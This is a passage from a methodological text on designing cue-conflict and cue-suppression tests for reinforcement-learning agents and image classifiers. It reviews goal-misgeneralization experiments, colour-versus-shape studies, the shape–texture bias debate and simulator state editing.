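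The body-state row also shows how misleading recorded data can be. On recordings, the policy without body state looked as good as the full one, because the arm's position is mostly visible in the images. In a closed loop, it usually failed to grasp the object. To find out why, Chen and colleagues saved the simulator's state shortly before the grasp in runs where this policy had failed, and let each policy continue from there. The full policy succeeded in 94.4% of the continuations, so the grasp was usually still possible. The policy without body state succeeded in only 5.6%, partly because they had selected runs in which it failed. They also started it from matched moments in the full policy's successful runs, and it succeeded 38.9% of the time. It was therefore worse at grasping even from a good position, and its own earlier movements had made the grasp harder still.

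## Building a test in which cues disagree

Removing one of two redundant cues may not change the policy's behavior. A cue-conflict test keeps both cues but makes them point to different actions, as the mismatched grass-sand mazes did with the floor and the pill.

### The table of cue combinations

Suppose an agent has learned to walk to a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Every goal in training was both yellow and a line, so the agent could be following the colour or the shape. An experimenter can find out which in five steps:

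1. List the cues that agree in training. Here they are the colour and the shape. In other tasks the list may include an object's position, the direction of travel or the background.
2. Write out the combinations of those cues and mark the ones that occurred in training.
3. Build test levels for the missing combinations. They should include levels where each pair of cues disagrees, levels with each cue alone, and levels with none.
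4. Check that the competing cues are equally visible and equally easy to reach.
5. Record which cue the agent follows in each level, or that it follows neither, and measure its competence separately.

| Objects in the maze | In training? | What the agent's behaviour shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Yes | Whether it can do the task at all |
| Yellow gem and red line | No | Which cue wins when colour and shape disagree |
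| Yellow gem | No | Whether the colour is enough without the shape |
| Red line | No | Whether the shape is enough without the colour |
| Red gem | No | Whether it walks to any object |
| No object | No | How it moves when no goal is visible |
| Yellow line and an invisible object | No | How often it steps on an object by accident |

The conflict row identifies the stronger cue but does not show that the weaker one has no effect. An agent that takes the gem in every conflict may still walk to a red line when there is no gem, in which case it depends on both cues. The table grows quickly with more cues. Five cues require 16 kinds of test, made up of ten pairs, five single-cue levels and one empty level.

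A yes or no in the "In training?" column can be too coarse, because a combination may occur in training only rarely. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define when a training level can teach an agent to tell two goals apart. Suppose a mouse is meant to reach the cheese but might instead learn a "proxy" goal, reaching the corner where the cheese usually lies. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese. Training on such a level never penalises a policy for heading to the corner. This can be true even when the cheese is elsewhere, for instance if it lies on the only shortest path to the corner.

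Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the two goals. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If one training level in a hundred distinguishes the goals, this policy is within 0.01 of the best possible return, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum could produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this shows only that such an outcome is possible, because the result doesn't account for whether the network learns one goal more easily than the other. The table should therefore give each combination's share of the training levels.

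Scoring needs at least three outcomes, because an agent may reach neither object. If an agent reaches the gem in 45 of 100 conflict levels, the line in 15 and neither in 40, it chose the gem in 75% of the levels where it reached an object, but that figure leaves out the other 40. A competence measure, such as the number of steps taken or the death rate, helps explain those 40. It also helps explain even splits, because an agent that wanders aimlessly and one that pursues both objects equally can each reach the gem half the time.

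### Many cues at once

Testing cues in pairs becomes laborious when many of them agree. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, designed a test for image classifiers that compares all the cues at once. Each of $K$ cues takes $L$ values, and the training images contain only matching values, so the first colour always comes with the first shape and the first size. With four cues of three values each, training covers only three of the 81 combinations.

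The test images cover every combination. The score for cue $k$ is the share of predictions that match the label cue $k$ points to:

$$\text{acc}_k = \frac{1}{L^K} \sum_{i_1, \dots, i_K} P\big[f(X_{i_1, \dots, i_K}) = i_k\big].$$

Here $X_{i_1, \dots, i_K}$ is an image whose cues take the values $i_1$ to $i_K$, and $f$ is the classifier. A classifier that follows only colour scores 1 for colour. It scores $1/L$ for every other cue, because that cue agrees with the colour in $1/L$ of the combinations. With three values, an unused cue therefore scores 33% rather than zero.

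A single image can sometimes separate several cues. If small objects were class 1 in training, triangles class 2 and blue objects class 3, the label a classifier gives to a small blue triangle shows whether it used size, shape or colour.

Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on drawings whose colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label. All three scored near 100% for colour, and two of them scored about 33% for everything else. The ranking of the cues was the same across ten random initialisations. When the researchers varied colour at random instead of matching it to the label, new networks relied on size. The ranking also matched how simple each cue is to learn. The smallest network that could memorise the labels needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation.

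Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the matched cues. Ethnicity scored highest, but none of the three scores was high enough to explain why the networks were perfect on matched faces. They suggest that the networks used another, unlabelled cue, but a network that combines the three known cues could also produce this pattern. For example, a majority vote over three two-valued cues is always right when the cues agree, but it matches each cue in only 75% of all combinations.

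### Moving the coin and the cheese

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the founding experiments on game agents. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In one of the games, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was at a random accessible place, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

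An agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by measuring how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the visible coin less often than this baseline. The coin therefore had some effect on their behavior, though a much weaker one than their tendency to run right.

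They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin, even though a policy that ignored the coin would still have been close to optimal with so few conflict levels.

Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and getting stuck as capability failures, separately from reaching the end without the coin. But they measured these failures on the training levels, where the coin was usually in its normal place. Measuring competence on the test levels would have been more direct.

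Moving the coin separated it from the wall and the right-hand direction, but those two cues still coincided. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it continued through, so it was following the direction and not the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest predictions just before the wall and lower ones once the agent had passed through. A test that scored the critic's predictions would therefore have identified a different cue from one that scored the agent's movements.

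The team also tested another group's published CoinRun agent on the moved-coin levels, and it ran past the coin too. A reader of the team's online write-up pointed out that this check changed the look of the game as well as the coin's position. The agent had trained on the original version of the game, which shows grey squares in the top left of the screen, and the test levels came from a later version without them. The main result is unaffected, because the team's own agents trained and played on the later version. An experimenter could separate the two changes by running the published agent on the later version with the coin in its usual place.

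In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when it appeared elsewhere in the test, the agent still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better on fully random mazes, but they continued to use the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

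A later paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), found that the same policy goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. The straight-line distance from the point where the two routes split to the cheese helps predict which it will do, even after controlling for the number of steps along the path. An overall percentage therefore depends on how many of the test mazes put the cheese near the route to the corner. Reporting results separately for near and distant cheese avoids this problem.

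### The yellow gem and the red line

The coin and cheese games tested an object against a location. Langosco and colleagues also tested two visual cues against each other. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random position in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. The figure excludes runs where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent seemed to follow colour rather than shape.

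Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result by training over 1,000 agents and running them for more than 10 million episodes. In the original code, they found that the gem was visible to the agent more often than the line. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in only about 20%, so in many of the original tests the agent may have gone to the gem because the red line had disappeared. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

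They therefore built a simpler maze, always five squares by five, with no dead ends and objects in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to repeat the experiment with many random seeds. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. Each agent played the same 1,000 test levels.

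Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence by average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random one took about 96. The average can mislead, because an agent that solves most levels in 4 steps but gets stuck in the rest may average 200 steps. They report that this was rare.

They also measured how often an agent picks up an object by accident. With a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze, agents stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on the way to the line. An agent that always heads for the gem should therefore reach it first in only about 80% of levels, and this is the baseline for a full preference. If the agent heads for the gem in a share $p$ of levels and for the line in the rest, the share of levels in which it reaches the gem first is

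$$g = 0.8p + 0.2(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{g - 0.2}{0.6}.$$

A raw score of 65% then means that the agent was heading for the gem in 75% of levels. The 20% applies only to these small mazes, so it can't be used to correct the 89% from the original experiment. Some agents trained on a red line reached it before a blue or green one in more than 80% of levels, which suggests that they were avoiding the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these agents may have treated that line as a wall.

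### Tracing the preference to a colour channel

When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents went to the gem, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem. A general preference for colour over shape would not explain why the line's colour mattered, since neither red nor green is yellow.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain the difference by how the agent receives colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. All of these work equally well in training. On a black background, they lead to different choices in the test:

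| Channel the agent uses | Red line against yellow gem | Green line against yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both objects show up, and the line has the trained shape | Only the gem shows up |
| Green | Only the gem shows up | Both objects show up, and the line has the trained shape |

An agent that uses only the green channel will appear to follow colour when the line is red and shape when the line is green, even though it is using the same rule in both cases.

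This account alone does not explain why so few agents in the first experiment went to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the textured backgrounds, whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. When these agents were offered a red line and a green line together, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference.

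If the channel determines the choice, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. This is good evidence that the channel matters, but much of the variation remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it probably used shape as well.

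A further experiment did not fit the account. Pure red appears in only one channel on a black background, so agents trained on a red line could detect it only through that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected this to remove the misgeneralisation, but when they tested 100 such agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. They could not explain this result. They also found agents that reached invisible objects in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement, so some agents had a way of searching that needed no visible goal.

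### A larger set of objects

When cues disagree, agents do not follow colour in every maze. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

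To summarise so many choices, they gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted probability that the agent chooses $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The agents therefore chose fairly consistently, although they had never been trained to choose between these objects. The ranking also included "neither", with its score fixed at zero. Most objects scored below zero, meaning that agents usually did not pursue them. A score based only on the episodes where an agent reached something would not have shown this.

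On average, shape influenced choices more than colour did, the reverse of the 2022 result. Brown and Young attribute this to a known tendency of convolutional networks, but the 2022 agents also used convolutional networks, so the type of network cannot be the whole explanation. The experiments also differed in their mazes, colours and shapes, and the particular shape clearly mattered. An agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. Asking whether agents depend on colour or shape is therefore too general for such a test, as is asking about shape or texture in the long debate over image classifiers.

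The list of cues should also cover earlier training. In the two-stage experiments, an agent trained first to reach a blue diamond and then to reach a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds at the end. A list of only the second-stage cues would have left out the colour blue and the diamond shape.

### One policy and its training procedure

The result of a cue-conflict test on one agent may not hold for another agent trained the same way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed only the seed and got agents that were equally good at reaching the yellow line but made opposite choices in the conflict test. If they had trained only one agent, they could have reported a preference for either the green line or the gem, depending on the seed.

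To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which appears in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another performed worse than random movement when both lines appeared in a single channel. Behaviour that occurs once in 512 training runs has about a 2% chance of appearing among ten agents and an 18% chance among a hundred. Some of these results may be due to chance, since the search covered 22 measurements for each agent. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the margins were so small that they attributed this to noise.

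Seeds do not always matter this much. In the image tests by Scimeca and colleagues, the networks relied on colour with every initialisation. This is probably because colour was much easier to learn than the other cues, whereas the red and green channels are about equally useful for finding a yellow line, so small random differences in training can determine which one a policy uses. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than a comparison of two agents, such as the one trained on the cross and the one trained on the diamond.

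Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, provide a way to measure how far agents from the same procedure agree. They trained groups of agents with eight algorithms on three Atari games, varying only incidental features such as the seed. They then edited game states, for instance by removing a shelter in *Space Invaders*, and compared the actions of ten agents in each edited state. With $N$ agents, their score is

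$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{JSD}}{\log_2 N},$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures in bits how much the agents' action distributions differ. A score of 1 means that all the agents act alike. The scale is less strict than it looks: if five of ten agents always move left and five always move right, the divergence is 1 bit and the score is still $1 - 1/\log_2 10 \approx 0.70$.

Agents that scored well in the games often disagreed about what to do in the edited states. Early in training, some groups agreed closely because every agent kept choosing the same default action. An experimenter comparing seeds therefore needs to measure competence as well as agreement.

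The same kind of test works on text. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes models trained to classify sequences of brackets. The training examples fitted both a nesting rule, which requires brackets to nest properly, and a counting rule, which requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The test sequences had equal numbers but did not nest. When answers are scored by the nesting rule, an accuracy of 0% means that the model follows the counting rule perfectly, not that it failed to learn.

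The result of a cue-conflict test can depend on when in training the experimenter saved the copy of the model being tested. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), language models trained with different seeds performed equally well on familiar sentences throughout training. But on sentences where a rule about sentence structure and a rule about word order gave different answers, some models kept switching between the two rules.

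## What a cue-conflict score does and does not measure

A cue-conflict test usually produces a percentage, such as the share of mazes in which an agent went to the yellow gem rather than the red line. The longest-running dispute over what such a percentage means is about whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The dispute began with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). CNNs are convolutional neural networks, then the standard image classifiers, and ImageNet is the photograph collection on which they usually train. Geirhos and colleagues first tried images with a single cue. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but they had trained on photographs, so these images may have been too unfamiliar. To avoid this problem, Geirhos and colleagues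 used images that looked more natural but had conflicting shape and texture cues.

The team collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. This produced 1,280 images, and the team excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture matched. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons.

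If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, the shape score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape score was 81%, so the preference for texture came largely from the training images rather than the network's design. The new network also serves as a positive control for the test, since its training should have made it follow shape and its score was high as expected.

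### Preference, sensitivity and reliance

Readers have taken the shape score as an answer to three questions:

- preference: which cue does the system follow when the two disagree?
- sensitivity: how well does it respond to one cue on its own?
- reliance: how much performance does it lose in ordinary use when someone removes the cue?

A classifier's preference between cues can differ completely from its sensitivity to each cue and its reliance on them. Suppose a classifier recognises every animal perfectly from its outline alone or its fur alone, and follows the fur when the two conflict. It always prefers texture, but it is fully sensitive to both cues and relies on neither, because removing either one doesn't reduce its accuracy.

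Some researchers still treat preference and reliance as the same thing. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) interpreted a shift towards shape on conflict images as a large reduction in texture reliance. *The Shape of Events* (2026) found a similar shift, but described it only as a change of preference and ran separate tests that scrambled or removed cues.

### What the ratio leaves out

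Even as a measure of preference, the score discards a lot. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compare a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% with one that names them in 80% and 20%:

$$\frac{8}{8+2} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8.$$

The two models get the same score, even though the first followed one of the cues in 100 of the 1,000 images and the second did so in all of them. The first model gave an unrelated answer for the other 900.

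The score can also rise without the model getting better at recognising shape. For example, a model that names the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 60% scores 25%. If further training reduces the texture answers to 20% of images and does not change the shape answers, the score doubles to 50%.

The score also depends on the list of permitted answers. The networks had learned 1,000 labels, but the test considers only 16 categories, so a network whose first choice is "rabbit", which is not on the list, and whose second choice is "cat" gets credit for recognising a cat. Across a range of CNNs, Kim and colleagues found that the restricted list raised accuracy from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture. With the full list, the networks' first answers matched neither cue in about three quarters of the images. Switching to the full list lowers the shape score of an ordinary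 ResNet-50 from 22% to 18%, but raises it from 74% to 90% for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to pixels.

### Whether the images contain the intended cues

The score also assumes that each image contains one clear shape and one clear texture. People asked by Kim and colleagues to name both got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. Nearly everyone had recognised the original texture pictures, so the repainting must have made many textures unrecognisable, and checking each cue before mixing them is not enough.

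In one of the original control experiments, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but participants still mostly chose the shape. The researchers concluded that people find shape very hard to ignore. But people can't choose a texture they don't recognise, so part of the 95.9% may reflect poor textures.

Some textures also contain shapes. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its "texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. A network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the small bottle outlines rather than a texture.

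Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add two objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The repainting covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up far more of the image than the shape does. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. A control from the original experiment partly supports the first objection. When Geirhos and colleagues put the texture only inside the object's outline, the networks still leaned towards texture, but less strongly.

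### One cue per image

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, in which each image contains a single cue. For shape, they cut the object out of a photograph, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, they took patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained. The set has 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. People named the shapes correctly 99% of the time and the textures 87%.

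The metric uses the network's full ranking of labels. If the correct label for image $i$ comes in at rank $r_i$, the sensitivity over $N$ images is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}.$$

If the correct labels for three images rank first, second and fourth, the sensitivity is $(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14)/3 \approx 0.58$, while plain accuracy would be about 0.33. Shape and texture have separate sensitivity scores.

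An ordinary ResNet-50 has a sensitivity of 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture. The network with the 74% shape score has 0.43 and 0.50. It is worse at recognising both cues, so its high score does not mean that it has learned to see shapes better. (It may also cope badly with white outlines on black, which are a long way from photographs.)

Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark on 32 versions of ResNet-50 by checking that training methods meant to encourage shape raised the measured preference for shape, and that training against misleading pixel changes did not. The second expectation is open to question, which weakens this support. If researchers accept a benchmark because it confirms an expectation, they can't also use the benchmark as evidence for that expectation.

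They also compute a "preference" by dividing the shape sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities. But no image in the set puts the two cues in conflict, and the two sensitivities were measured on different categories of object. The ratio therefore compares how well the network can use each cue, but doesn't show which one it would follow if they conflicted.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

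Burgert and colleagues object less to how the conflict images were made than to what people conclude from them. A cue may win a conflict because it is conspicuous, they argue, even if the network hardly needs it for ordinary photographs. To measure reliance, they weakened one feature at a time in 800 ordinary images from 16 categories:

- for overall shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces;
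- for local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid;
- for texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges;
- for colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each system kept. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

| | Overall shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
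|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy without much of the texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the apparent preference for texture may have been a response to small shapes within the textures. Networks with the same architecture depended more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images.

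However, the comparison between 80% and 28% is flawed because the two treatments differed in strength. By the team's own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The larger loss from shuffling may partly reflect this difference.

Shuffling also adds a grid of hard edges between the pieces. To test the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues copied them from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. This is a sham edit, a control that reproduces the side effects of a change without the change itself. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet50 kept 7% of its accuracy after shuffling and 54% with the grid lines alone. The lines accounted for about half of the loss, although they also cut across some contours. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, kept 35% after shuffling and 91% with the lines alone.

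The choice of transformation can matter more than the choice of feature. Repainting a photograph in the style of a random painting gives it a false texture, while smoothing only removes some of the texture it has. When Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs repainted this way, the share of images with the right label among its top five guesses fell from 92.9% to 16.4%.

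### Matching the damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to correct for differences in how much useful information each transformation destroys. They point out that a drop in accuracy depends on this loss as well as on how much the network relies on the feature. Measures of edges or fine detail don't reveal how much useful information was lost. Sliding an image of a cat sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the standard shape measures, but the cat is still easy to recognize.

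Their solution is to measure how far each transformation blurs the boundaries between categories. They describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and use the clean images to find the combinations that best separate the 16 categories. Let $S_B$ be the spread between category averages and $S_W$ the spread of images within their categories. Separability is $J = S_B / S_W$, and the Semantic Degradation Index is

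$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If separability is 4 for clean images and 1 after blurring, the index is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and grid distortion, which warps the image, to weaken shape, applying each at many strengths. They then compared the two at equal values of the index. All five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture and reverses the earlier conclusion.

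The matching may not have caused the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both of the earlier transformations. Even at one unmatched pair of settings, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Blur also softens outlines as well as surfaces, so it weakens some shape cues. The evidence that warping destroys shape comes from the same measures that can give misleading results after a five-pixel shift.

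The index has its own weakness because the team found the best-separating combinations, starting from as many as 512 components, on the same 800 images they used to measure clean separability. This probably makes the clean categories look further apart than they are. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the transformations, networks and images they used. Comparing treatments at equal damage is sound, but whether ordinary CNNs rely more on texture or on local shape remains unsettled.

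### Three tests on the same classifiers

The dispute is hard to resolve partly because nobody controls how useful shape and texture are in real photographs. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled this by laying one of ten artificial textures over small photographs from ten categories and choosing how often the texture matched the object. They then trained simple classifiers on the outputs of six fixed image networks and on raw pixels, and ran several tests on each. The figures are average percentages.

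| Texture matched the object in training | 10% of images | 75% of images | 100% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on images like those in training | 58 | 91 | 100 |
| Conflict: names the object | 57 | 45 | 11 |
| Conflict: names the texture | 5 | 29 | 86 |
| Texture removed: names the object | 66 | 63 | 36 |
| Object mostly removed: names the texture | 11 | 48 | 84 |

In the middle column, the object beats the texture, with a conflict score of $45/(45+29) = 61\%$. Someone who read that score as reliance might think the texture hardly mattered. Yet accuracy falls from 91% to 63% when it is gone. Even that probably understates the texture's contribution, because removing the overlay also makes the object easier to see. (In the first column, where the texture carried no information, removing it raised accuracy.)

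In the last column, the classifiers follow the texture in nearly every conflict, but they still name 36% of objects correctly without it, compared with 10% for guessing. The conflict test alone would not have shown that they had learned something about the objects.

Unlike suppression, conflict tests show directly what a system does when its cues disagree, which is often when a shortcut causes harm. For the imaginary classifier that can use either outline or fur, suppressing either cue alone would not reduce performance, and only a conflict test would reveal that it favors fur over outline.

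### Weak evidence or low weight

A cue can lose a conflict because it was hard to read or because the system gives it little weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate the two explanations with single-cue trials. They put 2,765 questions to four models that read both text and images. Each question came with a passage supporting one answer and an image supporting another. They also asked each question with only the passage, only the image, and neither.

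They measured each preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the passage's answer divided by the probability of the image's answer. Let $\pi_0$ be the log-odds with neither source. The evidence from the passage, $e_T$, is how far the passage alone moves the log-odds away from $\pi_0$, and $e_V$ is the same for the image. The predicted log-odds with both present are

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0,$$

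where $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights the model gives to text and vision. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on trials in which at most one source was degraded, and tested them on new questions with both degraded. The formula explained between 69% and 86% of the variation, depending on the model. With both weights fixed at 1, it explained only 48% to 72%. How strongly a model responds to each cue alone is therefore not quite enough to predict which one wins.

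One of the models, Qwen3.5, weights text only about two thirds as heavily as vision. On questions about real-world scenes, the passages supplied 2.88 times as much evidence as the images, so text contributed $2.88 \times 0.675 \approx 1.9$ times as much as vision, and the model tended to follow the text. On scanned documents, the ratio of evidence was 1.44, so text contributed $1.44 \times 0.661 \approx 0.95$ times as much as vision, and the model slightly favored the image. Blurring the image slightly made the model favor the text again.

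### Choosing a test

A conflict test shows which cue dominates, while suppressing a cue shows how much performance depends on it. Both tests need single-cue trials as well, because their results are hard to interpret without them.

Suppose a delivery robot finds the right door by its number and its colour. To test what would happen if someone repainted the doors in each other's colours, the experimenter should swap the colours and record how often the robot follows the number, the colour or neither. To test what would happen if the paint faded, the experimenter should instead remove different amounts of the colour and measure how many deliveries still arrive. Trials with only a number or only a colour help explain both results. They show whether a robot that ignores the number in a conflict can read it at all, and whether a robot that delivers just as well without colour is unable to use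 colour or can manage with the number alone.

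## Editing the environment and leaving the policy alone

An experimenter who wants to swap the colours of two doors can repaint the doors or recolour them in the robot's camera images. Editing the images is quicker but easier to get wrong. A repainted door also tints the floor in front of it and changes its reflection in a nearby window. The camera records these effects automatically, but someone editing the images has to add each one by hand.

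Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, describe the same difference in causal terms. A video game draws each image from the game state (the positions of the ball, the paddle and so on) by a fixed process, and the network turns the image into an action. Editing the pixels overrides the drawing process and can produce an image that no game state would. The network's response to such an image may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Editing the game state leaves the drawing process intact, so the network receives an image made in the usual way.

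### Three classes of edit

Atrey and colleagues sort edits by whether they change the pixels, the game state and the concept under study:

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene left to right |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes by accident | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

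In the game *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. If an experimenter mirrors the whole scene left to right, a gap in the wall moves to the other side but is still a gap.

A fat-hand intervention changes more than the experimenter intended. Suppose someone tests whether a maze agent depends on the colour of a door by teleporting the agent to a door of another colour. The colour changes, but so do the agent's distance from the exit and its view of the walls, and any of these could explain a change in its action.

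Whether an edit is a good test depends on the question. Teleporting the agent is a poor test of whether it depends on door colour, but a reasonable test of whether it depends on its own position. Editing the state can also change more than the input being tested. For example, removing a parked lorry from a simulated street may reveal a pedestrian behind it.

### Running the comparison

With a simulator that can save and restore its state, the procedure has six steps:

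1. Fix the random seed and run the episode to the moment of interest.
2. Save the state of the world and the state of the policy. A policy with internal memory will start the next step wrongly if the experimenter restores only the world.
3. Continue from the saved state without any edit. This branch should reproduce the original run exactly, and if it doesn't, the seed fails to control some source of randomness.
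4. Go back to the saved state, change the cue under test, and continue.
5. Go back again, make a sham edit of similar size and kind that leaves the cue unchanged, and continue.
6. Compare the three branches, and repeat from many seeds and moments.

Suppose an agent reaches its goal in 90% of unedited runs. Its success rate falls to 30% when the experimenter moves a key three squares, and to 70% when a vase is moved three squares instead. Moving any object evidently disturbs this agent, so the key's position accounts for only about 40 points of the 60-point drop. This subtraction assumes that both moves cause the same general disturbance.

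Fixing the seed can also give misleading results if the simulator draws all its random numbers from one sequence, as many do. If the edit removes an enemy that used some of those numbers, each later number goes to a different event, and the branches diverge for reasons unrelated to the cue. Giving each object its own sequence prevents this problem, and averaging over many seeds reduces its effect.

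### The floor-memory maze

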